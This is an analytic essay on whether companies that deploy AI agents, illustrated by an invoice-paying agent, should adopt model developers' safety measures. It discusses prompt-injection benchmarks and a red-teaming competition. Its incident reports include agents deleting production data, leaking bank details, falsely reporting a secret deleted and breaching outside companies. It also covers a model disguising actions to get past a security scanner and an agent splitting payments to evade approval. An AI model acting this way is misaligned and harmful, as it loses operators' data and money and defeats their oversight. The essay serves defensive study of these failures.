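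| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zhang and colleagues | Containment score out of 100 (higher is safer) | 62.3 (Codex) | 39.4 (Claude Code) |

Bai and colleagues found that even the choice of safest model depended on the harness. Of the four models they ran in all three harnesses, GLM-5.2 did best in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 did best in the other two, so a builder that chose a model by its ranking in one harness could easily choose the wrong one. Another model graded the runs. In a sample, its grades for whether an attack had succeeded matched fixed checks 89.7% of the time, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but a gap of 42 points is unlikely to be.

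Detecting an attack was often not enough to stop it. In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 flagged a specific security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. So in at least 29% of runs, the attack succeeded even though the model flagged a risk. An invoice agent that behaved like this might report that a bank account looks suspicious and prepare the payment anyway.

The delayed attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied are the hardest for an ordinary model test to reproduce. In each of their 328 cases, the harness saves an attacker's text, for example in a memory entry or a session summary, and a harmless request in a later session sets it off. When the researchers removed any essential part of this chain, the attacks' success rate fell from 25.8% to at most 2.5%. A test that ends with the conversation would therefore miss almost all of these failures.

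GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in Claude Code may be partly due to a mismatch between the model and the harness. Feng and colleagues chose not to run OpenAI's models in Claude Code because it drops their earlier reasoning every time it sends the conversation back. A builder could still run Sol in Claude Code without knowing about this problem, and testing Sol in its own harness wouldn't reveal it. The choice of model also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues kept Claude Code and changed the model, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7.

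A builder can also use the harness to make a given model safer. In *SafeHarness* (2026), adding defences around the model DeepSeek-Chat reduced the rate of unsafe runs by 18.7 to 22.8 percentage points, depending on the type of agent.

The main evidence on the other side is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which compared six models used directly with the same models inside three scaffolds (much the same thing as harnesses). It scored 60,112 answers on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the scaffolds changed average scores by less than one point. The third, which splits a question up among several copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points, partly because it often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions and so partly changed the test. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%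 of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

In these benchmarks, the model only answers questions and has nothing to delete, send or pay for. It is quite possible that changing the harness would leave a model's answers about social bias intact but make it handle a bank transfer less safely. The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. With the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy benchmark and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration has to be tested.

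### Attacks hidden in ordinary work

Early comparisons of chatbots and agents focused on whether a model would refuse an openly malicious request. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, found that leading models with tools were surprisingly willing to carry out such requests. Those models are now obsolete, and more recent failures tend to be less overtly criminal. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, found that agents were better at rejecting suspicious-looking attacks than at handling risks in normal work. Unsafe behaviour often came from doing too much, such as gathering information the task didn't need or changing files that should have been left alone.

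*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large competition in the spring of 2025 that measured how much the source of an attack matters. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, with simulated tools for tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

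| Share of sessions in which the attack succeeded | Attacker talks to the agent | Attack hidden in data the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| Agent takes a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Agent reveals confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |

A developer that tested these models only in conversation would have seen results like those in the middle column. The retailer has more reason to worry about the last column, because its agent reads other people's documents all day. The rates don't show what to expect in ordinary use, because the participants were skilled, motivated and free to keep trying.

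Models have improved since then. Astra resisted Gray Swan's hidden attacks much better than its predecessor did. In the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better against attacks hidden in its surroundings than against harmful requests from the user, though the other ten models did worse against the hidden attacks. Resistance to prompt injection therefore depends partly on the model, and developers can improve it. But in the competition there was little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted, so builders can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

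*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents in a less controlled setting. The agents ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, four of them on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted use of the command line. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail, and the paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

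In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall everything. Another agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and the owner's bank account details. An agent also gave someone a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person.

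A retailer's inbox is full of bank details, so the last two failures would be serious in an invoice agent. A test with a single user leaves out the conditions that led to them. Several people besides the owner could write to these agents, and the agents often did what those people asked. Better training might make a model less likely to comply with such requests, but the harness could solve much of the problem by letting the agent look up only the records of the supplier it is corresponding with.

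Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of such failures and did not try to estimate how often they happen. They also gave their agents far more freedom than a careful company would, and the agents still resisted some of the attempts, including a request for help sending forged emails. The study is good evidence that these failures are possible with capable models, but we can learn little from it about how common they would be in a well-built product.

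### Three failures in products

In 2025, the coding platform Replit acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from a production database, according to Feng and colleagues. Development is where programmers try things out, while production holds the data a business is using. The model presumably made a bad decision, but it caused a loss because the agent had permission to delete production data while doing development work. A test of the model's tendencies might have shown that it sometimes deletes things it shouldn't. Limiting the agent's access would have protected the data whether or not a test caught this. Feng and colleagues also report that models have since become much better at avoiding destructive actions. This makes such a mistake less likely, but giving a development agent that access is still unwise.

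AgentWiki's *Lethal trifecta* reports a different problem at the coding tool Cline. An attacker used a prompt injection against a bot that sorted incoming reports from the public. The attacker obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software, and a malicious package went out. The product met all three of Willison's conditions, since the bot read text from strangers, could run commands and gave a route to valuable secrets. A capability evaluation would not have helped, because sorting reports is not a dangerous ability. A review of the bot's permissions would probably have caught the problem before launch if it had also covered the bot's connections to the publishing system. Monitoring might have caught the attack later, but only if it was fast enough to stop the release.

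The third failure, also found in 2025, was in Google's coding product Antigravity. Willison reports that security researchers at PromptArmor showed that a malicious web page could get the agent to collect passwords and code from a user's files and send them out through the product's own browser. This was a demonstration rather than a known theft. The model followed an instruction it should have ignored, and the product gave it the secrets and a way to send them. Testing the finished product with fake passwords and hostile web pages, as developers already test their models, would have had a good chance of finding the flaw before customers did. Google makes both Antigravity and the Gemini model that ran in it, so the flaw cannot be blamed on a builder that knew too little about the model.

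## Why treat the developer's measures as a template for everyone who deploys agents?

Checks of the kind that developers already run on their models might have prevented the failures at Replit, Cline and Google. Some people conclude that every company that builds or runs an agent should treat the developer's release measures as a template. The argument runs as follows:

1. The danger continues after the release, because an agent has real tools and data that the model alone did not have.
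2. Some failures appear only in use, so no set of tests before the release can find them all.
3. Whoever grants the agent its permissions is best placed to limit the damage.
4. The developer's measures come down to five functions: test, limit, watch, stop and learn. A company can perform them on its own product without having trained the model.

There is good evidence that the danger continues after a model's release and that use reveals new failures. The same model can do far more harm in one harness than in another, and a developer does not choose its customers' harnesses. OpenAI also had to build new tests after its long-running model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed.

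The claim about permissions is nearly self-evident for the invoice agent, because the model's developer doesn't control the retailer's payment system. In a letter on cyberdefence that OpenAI published in August 2026, the signatories ask every organisation to build in "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. Developers benefit when their customers take on this work, but the advice is standard in computer security.

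The claim that any operator can perform the five functions is weaker. A company of ten people can run a test, but the test may be poor, and the company may lack the money or access to do better. Even if a company can perform these functions, it doesn't follow that it should be required to. A builder that bore all the losses from its mistakes would have enough reason to test without a legal duty. But some of those losses fall on others, such as a supplier whose payment goes to a fraudster, so a builder that considers only its own losses will probably test too little.

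The argument supports adapting the developer's measures to invoices, not repeating its bioweapons tests.

### Who makes the argument

The open letter of 13 October 2026 applies part of this argument to models that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its signatories, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports 499 signatories by 19 October. They want research that makes models more predictable, and stronger containment so that less depends on predicting them. If a model stays connected to outside systems, they think its permissions should reflect how hard its behaviour is to predict. They also want organisations to report containment failures to an international body, which would eventually make the failures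 public.

It is less clear whether the letter covers an invoice agent. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so a software company that builds on Astra is, on a literal reading, deploying a "cyber-capable" model. But OpenAI keeps the most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary customers, and the incidents behind the letter mostly happened while developers were testing models. The letter is better support for containing dangerous models than for requiring the same measures of everyone who deploys an agent.

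In an Observer commentary, a writer who advises companies interprets the letter as applying to every company that uses such systems. The writer wants the largest buyers, such as banks and retailers, to put requirements for agents into their contracts. The commentary uses the example of Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, concealed losses of about £827 million. Leeson also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. The writer concludes that no agent should control the only authoritative record of its actions, and that consequential actions need a second approver.

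The essay on the "factory-gate fallacy", since revised, asks whether people with safety skills should work for model developers or for the companies that use the models. It argues that a developer cannot see its customers' working conditions or notice when they grow careless, so each organisation needs its own people who can. This does not quite show that each organisation needs the developer's measures, but those measures do need people to carry them out.

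The essay also proposes staffing levels based on how many people a system affects each week. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 would need one part-time owner with the authority to halt it, while one that affects more than a million would need an owner, an independent validator and internal auditors. The number of people is a rough guide to the danger, though, because an agent that pays 200 suppliers could lose more money in a week than a chatbot that answers a million shoppers.

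Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. In a 2026 survey by the communications company Sinch, 74% of organisations that ran AI agents for customer communication had shut one down or rolled it back, and the figure was 81% among those with fully mature governance. The essay infers that mature organisations notice failures that others miss. That may be true, but these organisations may also run more agents or have run them for longer.

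Both versions of the essay make an exception for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. No customer could repair that kind of damage, so the writer thinks the developer's tests and refusals are essential there. In the revised version, the writer also doubts that developers will solve the problem.

### ChatGPT agent's own assessment

OpenAI has already given a product agent its own release assessment. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse websites, run code and read a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the risks of both the product and the model.

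OpenAI expected prompt injections could do more damage than in its earlier products, because the agent had more tools at once. It trained the agent to ask the user before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract private data from it, and it restricted what the agent could request from the internet while running code. When the agent worked in an email or bank account, a "watch mode" paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, and such tasks make up nearly all of an invoice agent's job.

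These controls mattered because the model did not always do better than the one before it. When an attacker in one test tried to get the agent to fetch private data and send it out, the agent resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the best version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. The 67% figure is for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it. In another test, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. A software company that copied only the model tests would have left out much of what OpenAI relied on.

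The assessment also had parts that an invoice agent would not need. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and had 16 testers with relevant doctorates try to get past the biological safeguards. But it also brought in several cybersecurity organisations for prompt injection, and a maker of payment agents has good reason to do the same.

The case is a limited precedent because OpenAI made both the new model and the new product and assessed them together. It shows that a release assessment can cover a product's permissions and controls, but not that a company with only API access could do such an assessment equally well. The assessment also had gaps. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, faulted OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

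### The five functions on an invoice agent

The software company can get most of its test cases from the retailer's records. It runs the agent on old invoices that clerks have paid or rejected and compares the agent's decisions with the clerks'. The test ledger has to show what the real ledger showed on the day each invoice arrived. Otherwise the agent would find that the retailer had already paid the invoice and reject it as a duplicate. Where the agent and the clerk disagree, a person works out who was right, since clerks make mistakes too. The company then adds forged invoices and hidden instructions, because the old records may contain few of either.

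The next stage is a trial in which the agent works on live invoices without payment rights. It prepares drafts that nobody pays from, while the clerks carry on as before. If the trial goes well, the retailer could let the agent make small payments to suppliers whose bank details have not changed for a year, and raise the limit later. This follows the rule in the Observer commentary that permissions should expand only for tasks that someone has independently tested, and in proportion to the damage a failure could cause. The early payments still need a low cap, because the trial can't reveal every fault in paying. For example, the bank's system might time out after accepting a payment, and the agent might send it again.

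Once the agent can make payments, the retailer needs a trajectory monitor. Suppose payments above £10,000 require approval, and the agent has an unapproved invoice for £24,000. It could split the invoice into three payments of £8,000, each within its permissions. Only a monitor that sees all three would detect that the agent had got around the rule.

A monitor needs good records. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* lists what to record for agents in biology, and most of the list also suits agents that handle invoices. It includes the original task, each revision of the plan, every tool call with the permissions used, requests for more access, and human approvals and refusals. The harness should write these records somewhere the agent cannot edit them, or the retailer would have the same weakness as Barings. The records will contain suppliers' bank details,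 so the company should also limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

Reading every run closely would be expensive. For biological risks, ChatGPT agent used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology, then a slower reasoning model to judge whether it was dangerous. The software company could similarly use simple rules to pick out runs with changed bank details, split payments or unusual sums, and have a model read only those runs in full. False alarms would still be a burden. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary invoices, the clerks would get 100 false alerts a day, which would take more than eight hours to check at five minutes each.

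A user of ChatGPT agent can pause or stop it at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, but nobody is watching an invoice agent overnight. The harness therefore needs automatic stop triggers, such as a limit on the total paid in an hour. A stop should cut off the agent's access to the payment system, since telling the model to stop might not work. The retailer will no longer have enough clerks to check 10,000 invoices a day, so it also has to decide in advance which suppliers to pay first if a stop creates a backlog.

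Finally, each incident should become a test. The software company saves the email, the state of the ledger and the version of the harness, and then replays the case after fixing the fault. It should do this many times, because a model can act differently on each run, and vary the details so that the fix covers more than one email. A builder has an advantage over its customers here, because it can turn a forgery that fools the agent at one retailer into a test for all of them. Companies can also share incidents with competitors. According to the Observer commentary, banks have pooled anonymous records of fraud, system failures and other operational losses since 2002, and their database now holds more than a million events.

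### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit. At 10,000 invoices a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 failures daily.

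| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 3,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The row for eight runs reflects OpenAI's manual test of ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, which is reassuring, but its failure rate could still be almost a third. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI warns that its method for calculating confidence intervals can understate uncertainty when a dataset is very small.

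The number of runs needed depends on the failure. If the 300 invoices were ordinary ones, a 1% failure rate would be a daily nuisance for the retailer and its suppliers. If they were all forgeries and the agent caught every one, the same 1% would apply only to forgeries. With one forged invoice a day, the agent would miss at most about one every 100 days. That may be tolerable if each forgery is worth a few hundred pounds, but not if one could be worth a million.

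Thirty thousand runs is only three days of the retailer's invoices. Checking the results is the hard part, because it would take people 500 hours at one minute per run, so it helps to have old invoices with known outcomes.

The calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones and that failures are independent. A fraudster will break both assumptions by resending a forgery that works. The results also apply only to the version the company tested, so a new model or new instructions would require new tests.

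Some serious failures are too rare for any affordable test to catch. InfoCom reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had breached real companies among more than 141,000 test runs. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a set of 300 runs would have missed the problem more than 99% of the time. The breaches happened because a testing partner's environment had accidentally stayed connected to the internet, so the rate depends on that mistake as well as on the models. For failures this rare, the software company has to rely on limits on what the agent can do, such as a cap on daily payments, which restricts the loss even if nobody has seen the failure before.

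### What banks, airlines and hospitals get from the maker

The factory-gate essay draws much of its support from older industries in which the operator has its own safety duties. Its main banking example is SR 11-7, which US regulators issued in 2011. This guidance required banks to manage the risks of the models they used, including any they bought, and to have informed and objective people challenge those models.

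US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, though both versions of the essay treat it as current. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, announced the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

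This weakens the analogy, but it still partly holds. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover agents. The consultancy iason reads the new guidance as keeping banks accountable for the conventional models they buy, even though they can see little of a vendor's proprietary components. Regulators have therefore not accepted limited access as an excuse for doing nothing. But they have also not worked out what a bank should do with an agent, so their guidance cannot serve as a ready-made template.

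The analogies also leave out what the operator receives from the maker. SR 11-7 told banks to get a vendor's test results and a clear account of the model's limitations and where its use might cause problems. An airline has to run its own safety-management system, with staff who look for hazards in its operations, but it starts with an aircraft that a regulator has certified, a manual that sets speed and weight limits, and detailed maintenance instructions. If a dangerous fault turns up at one airline, the manufacturer and the regulators warn the others. A hospital likewise gets a medical device with a stated purpose, instructions and warnings, and can report problems to a maker that has a duty to investigate them.

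The software company gets a model, some documentation and a system card. The card for Astra reports how often the model made unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's test scenarios. That is useful, but unlike an aircraft's operating limits, it does not define the conditions for safe use. The company cannot learn from it, for example, whether the model can reliably pay invoices below a certain sum from suppliers of a certain kind. A developer could hardly guarantee that for a model it also sells for writing code and planning holidays.

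The software company therefore needs its own tests more than an airline does, but it has less information to base them on. The analogies support placing a duty on operators, but in each of these industries the maker also has to tell the operator what the product can safely do.

### The laboratories' own failures

The developers' measures may seem an odd template in a year when several developers failed to contain their own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the Claude models in Anthropic's three breaches uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems. InfoCom reports that two of the companies learned of the breaches only when Anthropic told them. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had breached an outside company after a similar testing error. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Google's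 Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities.

In several of these cases, basic safety measures were missing. The failures would count more heavily against the template if the measures had been in place and had not worked. The open letter's signatories call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. One of them, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, thinks that isolating the test environment and granting fewer permissions could have prevented some of the breaches, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who did not sign, also blames engineering failures, even though he disagrees with the signatories about how dangerous AI is.

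OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, Fortune reports, so carelessness does not fully explain what happened. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that robust containment will probably take years. This is a reason to use several measures at once, because a flaw in the sandbox does less damage if a monitor quickly stops the run. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

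The failures do show that formally adopting a safety measure is not enough. If large companies with dedicated safety teams can leave a test environment online by mistake, a small software company will make similar mistakes, and requiring it to have a monitor would not ensure that anyone reads the alerts. At Barings, likewise, an internal audit flagged weaknesses the year before the bank collapsed, but management did not deal with them promptly.

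The software company can check for this by occasionally sending a forged invoice through the live system, without warning the clerks, and seeing whether anyone stops the payment. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released ChatGPT agent. It sent two days of its testers' traffic to the team that bans abusive accounts, and the team reviewed and banned every tester who had been active.

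## What can an application builder not see or do?

When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved, the company could read the model's reasoning and retrain it. The software company that sells the invoice agent can do neither because it only has access to the model through an API, and it may have only ten staff. The main objection to using the developer's measures as a template is that such a company lacks the access, expertise and background knowledge to carry them out, so a legal duty would produce paperwork but do little to improve safety. Reed and colleagues note that companies that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, even though they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs.

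### What an API reveals

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A developer can study the weights to find out why a model behaves as it does, and can change them through further training. A builder that uses an API never receives the weights and learns only what the developer publishes about the training. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, the revised version of the factory-gate essay, concedes that research on a model's inner workings needs the weights, saved copies from different stages of training and the computing power to experiment on them, and that developers have most of these.

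The next best evidence of why an agent did something is its chain of thought, but the main APIs withhold that too. According to *Thinking*, a November 2026 page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A builder can get a summary written by a different model, but on Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models the API omits it by default. The API may also refuse requests that tell the model to write its reasoning into its answer.

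The builder still pays for all the reasoning. It receives an encrypted copy, which it must send back with later requests so that the model can continue where it left off. The software company's records could therefore contain a full account of why the agent accepted a forged invoice, but the company would not be able to read it.

The other large developers have similar policies. As of June 2026, OpenAI offers summaries of its models' reasoning on request, though some companies may have to verify their identity first (*Reasoning models*). Google also provides summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning.

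Developers have a reason for this secrecy besides commercial advantage. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission, often using thousands of fake accounts to collect it. The copy can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Giving every builder the raw chain of thought would make distillation easier.

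How much access a builder has is partly its own choice, because it can get around the restriction by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning of the company's open models, which its hosted models do not offer. A builder that runs an open-weight model itself also has the weights, and nobody else can change the model it uses. But it gives up the monitoring that a developer would do on a hosted model.

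The software company can probably tolerate not seeing an invoice agent's chain of thought. The harness carries out every tool call, so the company can record the amount and account for every payment without access to the weights or the reasoning. A monitor can detect from the list of payments alone that the agent has split a large invoice to avoid an approval.

Seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor more when the agent has many ways to reach a goal. OpenAI's long-running model disguised its actions to get past a security scanner, but its purpose was explicit in its reasoning, so the evasion would have been harder to detect from the actions alone. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible without being true, so even the full text would not settle every case. The objection about access is therefore much stronger for a coding agent with broad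 permissions than for an agent that can only draft payments.

### Attacks on other customers

Suppose a fraudster hides the same instruction in emails to 50 retailers, each of which uses a different company's invoice agent. Each software company sees one strange email. If all 50 agents run on the same model, the model's developer may be able to see the whole campaign. The revised factory-gate essay acknowledges that, for the most part, only developers can see activity across an entire API.

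Anthropic's campaign against distillation shows how useful it can be to see activity across many accounts. The company applied its new restrictions to new accounts first because it saw the highest concentration of abuse there, which no single customer could have discovered. A software company with 200 retailers as customers has a small version of the same advantage, but it can't see attacks on its competitors. This objection would hold even if the company had better staff or more money.

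### When the model changes

A builder's tests apply to one version of a model, and the developer decides how long that version stays available. OpenAI offers some models in dated versions, such as the GPT-5.5 version dated 23 April 2026, and announces shutdown dates for models it plans to withdraw. The software company can stay on a dated version while it runs its test invoices on the replacement, and then switch. This is tedious, but a ten-person company can manage it.

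Changes to the services around the model are harder to guard against. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that one type of reasoning summary had started to come back empty. If the software company's monitor had relied on those summaries, it would have had nothing to check, and it would have kept reporting no problems unless the company had programmed it to treat an empty summary as a fault.

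Even an announced change can affect a builder's own safeguards. For some models and accounts, Anthropic now rejects requests in which the builder has altered an earlier part of the conversation, because people had used such edits to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. But an honest builder's harness might also edit the conversation to insert a reminder never to change a supplier's bank details, or to shorten a long conversation to save money. Anthropic offers other ways to do some of this, but the software company has to rewrite part of its harness and test it again.

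### Tests that need an unprotected model

An ordinary customer cannot find out how dangerous a model is, because it gets the model with the safeguards on. If a software company asks how to make a pathogen more infectious and the model refuses, the company learns only that the safeguards worked for that question, not what the model could do without them. Developers remove some of the safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities, but they do not give everyone that access. For example, Anthropic's *migration guide* describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved customers.

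If a maker of payment software tested the model by asking it hundreds of questions about pathogens, it would look much like a criminal to the model's developer. The developer's classifiers should flag those questions, and the company might lose its account.

This objection defeats any rule that would make every builder repeat the developer's dangerous-capability tests. Giving thousands of companies an unprotected model so they could run these tests would be unwise, because each copy or account could be stolen or misused. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also argues on efficiency grounds that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from producing prohibited content, work more reliably in the model than in overlapping versions made by each builder.

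### Who would do the work?

Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and deception also need experts who are hard to find. OpenAI brought in testers with relevant doctorates for ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards alone. Testing for deception is difficult even for specialists. When Apollo Research tested Astra, the model's outputs repeatedly mentioned that it was being evaluated.

A small software company has very little staff time for security. The revised factory-gate essay puts typical security teams at 1 to 1.5 full-time staff per hundred employees. At that ratio, a company of ten would have at most about six hours a week for all its security work.

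According to the essay, the real shortage is of funded jobs. It cites MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which accepts about 4–7% of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship, which accepts around 1.5%. These rates show that many people want to work in the field, but not how many of the rejected applicants could do the work well. The essay also acknowledges that developers pay more for the same people.

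Testing an invoice agent requires different expertise from testing a frontier model. Someone who has spent ten years paying suppliers will write more convincing forged invoices than a virologist would, and the retailer already employs such people. The software company may need a security specialist to test prompt injection, but perhaps only for a few weeks before each major release. Lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to excuse builders from weapons tests and subtle tests of deception, but not from the forged-invoice test.

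### Two meanings of "context"

People who object to duties on builders say that builders lack context about the model, such as why it behaves as it does and what its developer has already tested. People who favour these duties say that the developer lacks context about the business, such as whether a supplier really did change banks.

Suppose the software company finds that its agent sometimes pays the same invoice twice when the second copy is in another currency. The company doesn't know whether the model or the company's own instructions are at fault, or whether the developer has seen the problem before. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that builders depend on developers for assurances about a model's behaviour and information about its limitations.

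Reed and colleagues suggest three reasons why the organisation that runs the agent may not know about a risk. A company earlier in the chain may keep the risk confidential, may not know that it created the risk, or may have supplied something dangerous only in combination with other companies' work. Disclosure, some of which EU law requires, can help only with risks that somebody knows about, and that might not include the currency problem.

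Developers now publish more than they used to. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, complained that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation included vague assurances about reducing risks without supporting evidence. That complaint is now somewhat weaker, because the system card for Astra gives failure rates for many tests, but a builder still has to guess which rates matter for invoices.

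The model developer, by contrast, might see a request to pay £24,000 to a new account, along with all of the model's reasoning, and still be unable to tell whether the retailer owes the money. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that managing risk has to continue after the agent is in use.

Sometimes the developer does not keep the evidence either, because some customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement under which Anthropic does not store the data after the API returns its response. A classifier could still check a request while the model processes it, along with the earlier steps of the same run, which the harness resends each time. But the developer could not look back a week later for a pattern. If the agent split an invoice into several payments across separate runs, only the software company or the retailer would have the records to connect them.

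The traffic may also pass through another company's computers. Claude Fable 5.1 is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the revised factory-gate essay claims that developers cannot see how their models are used on Amazon's service, Bedrock. The essay cites no evidence for this. Developers do have some control there, since Anthropic's check for altered conversations covers accounts on all three clouds, but an automatic check does not give Anthropic's staff a record to investigate. When a builder runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may see nothing.

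The table shows roughly what each party could find out after the agent has accepted a forged invoice.

| Question | Model developer | Software company | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model have a known weakness of this kind? | Often | If the developer has disclosed it | If someone passes it on |
| What did the model write while reasoning? | Yes, if it handled and kept the traffic | A summary at most | Whatever the product shows |
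| Are other companies receiving the same attack? | Partly | Only among its own customers | No |
| What was the agent allowed to do? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Did the supplier change banks? | No | No | Yes, after a phone call |

No single company can answer every question, but each is still responsible for the work it can do despite the context it lacks. For example, the software company can make the harness hold a payment without knowing why the model trusts a forged letterhead.

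### What agent makers disclose

The objections would be less worrying if builders were already testing their agents well, but there is little public evidence that they are. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents up to 31 December 2025 and asked the companies for corrections.

| What they found | Agents, out of 30 |
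| --- | --- |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. This would fit with access to the model making testing easier, but these companies are also rich and under close public scrutiny, which could also explain the system cards.

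Lack of ability cannot explain everything that builders leave undone. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2, a common audit standard for data security. These audits take effort, and builders go through them largely because business customers ask for them. A data security audit reveals little about whether an agent will pay a forged invoice, but it shows that builders can arrange outside checks when customers insist.

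Developers disclosed the least safety information about business agents, the group closest to the invoice agent. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety fields they checked, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot had an outside company try to break into the product but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use the agents they set up, and that customers can't inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

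The Index measures disclosure, so some companies may have run good tests and kept the results private. Only four of the 30 agents' makers sent substantive comments. The Index also leaves out specialised products, so an agent built only for invoices would not appear in it. A narrow product may be easier to test, but fewer people are likely to notice if its maker doesn't test it.

### The cost of monitoring

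Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that most companies lack the systems to watch agents in real time. Large companies struggle too. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

The first difficulty is recording what agents do. Srikumar and Nguyen think it would be impractical for a bank to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call from the agents that sign up its new clients. They give no figure, and for an agent that processes invoices the amount of data looks manageable. If each run produced 200 kilobytes of text, 10,000 runs a day would produce about 2 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. They also raise a harder problem, which is that different companies hold different parts of the record and do not share them.

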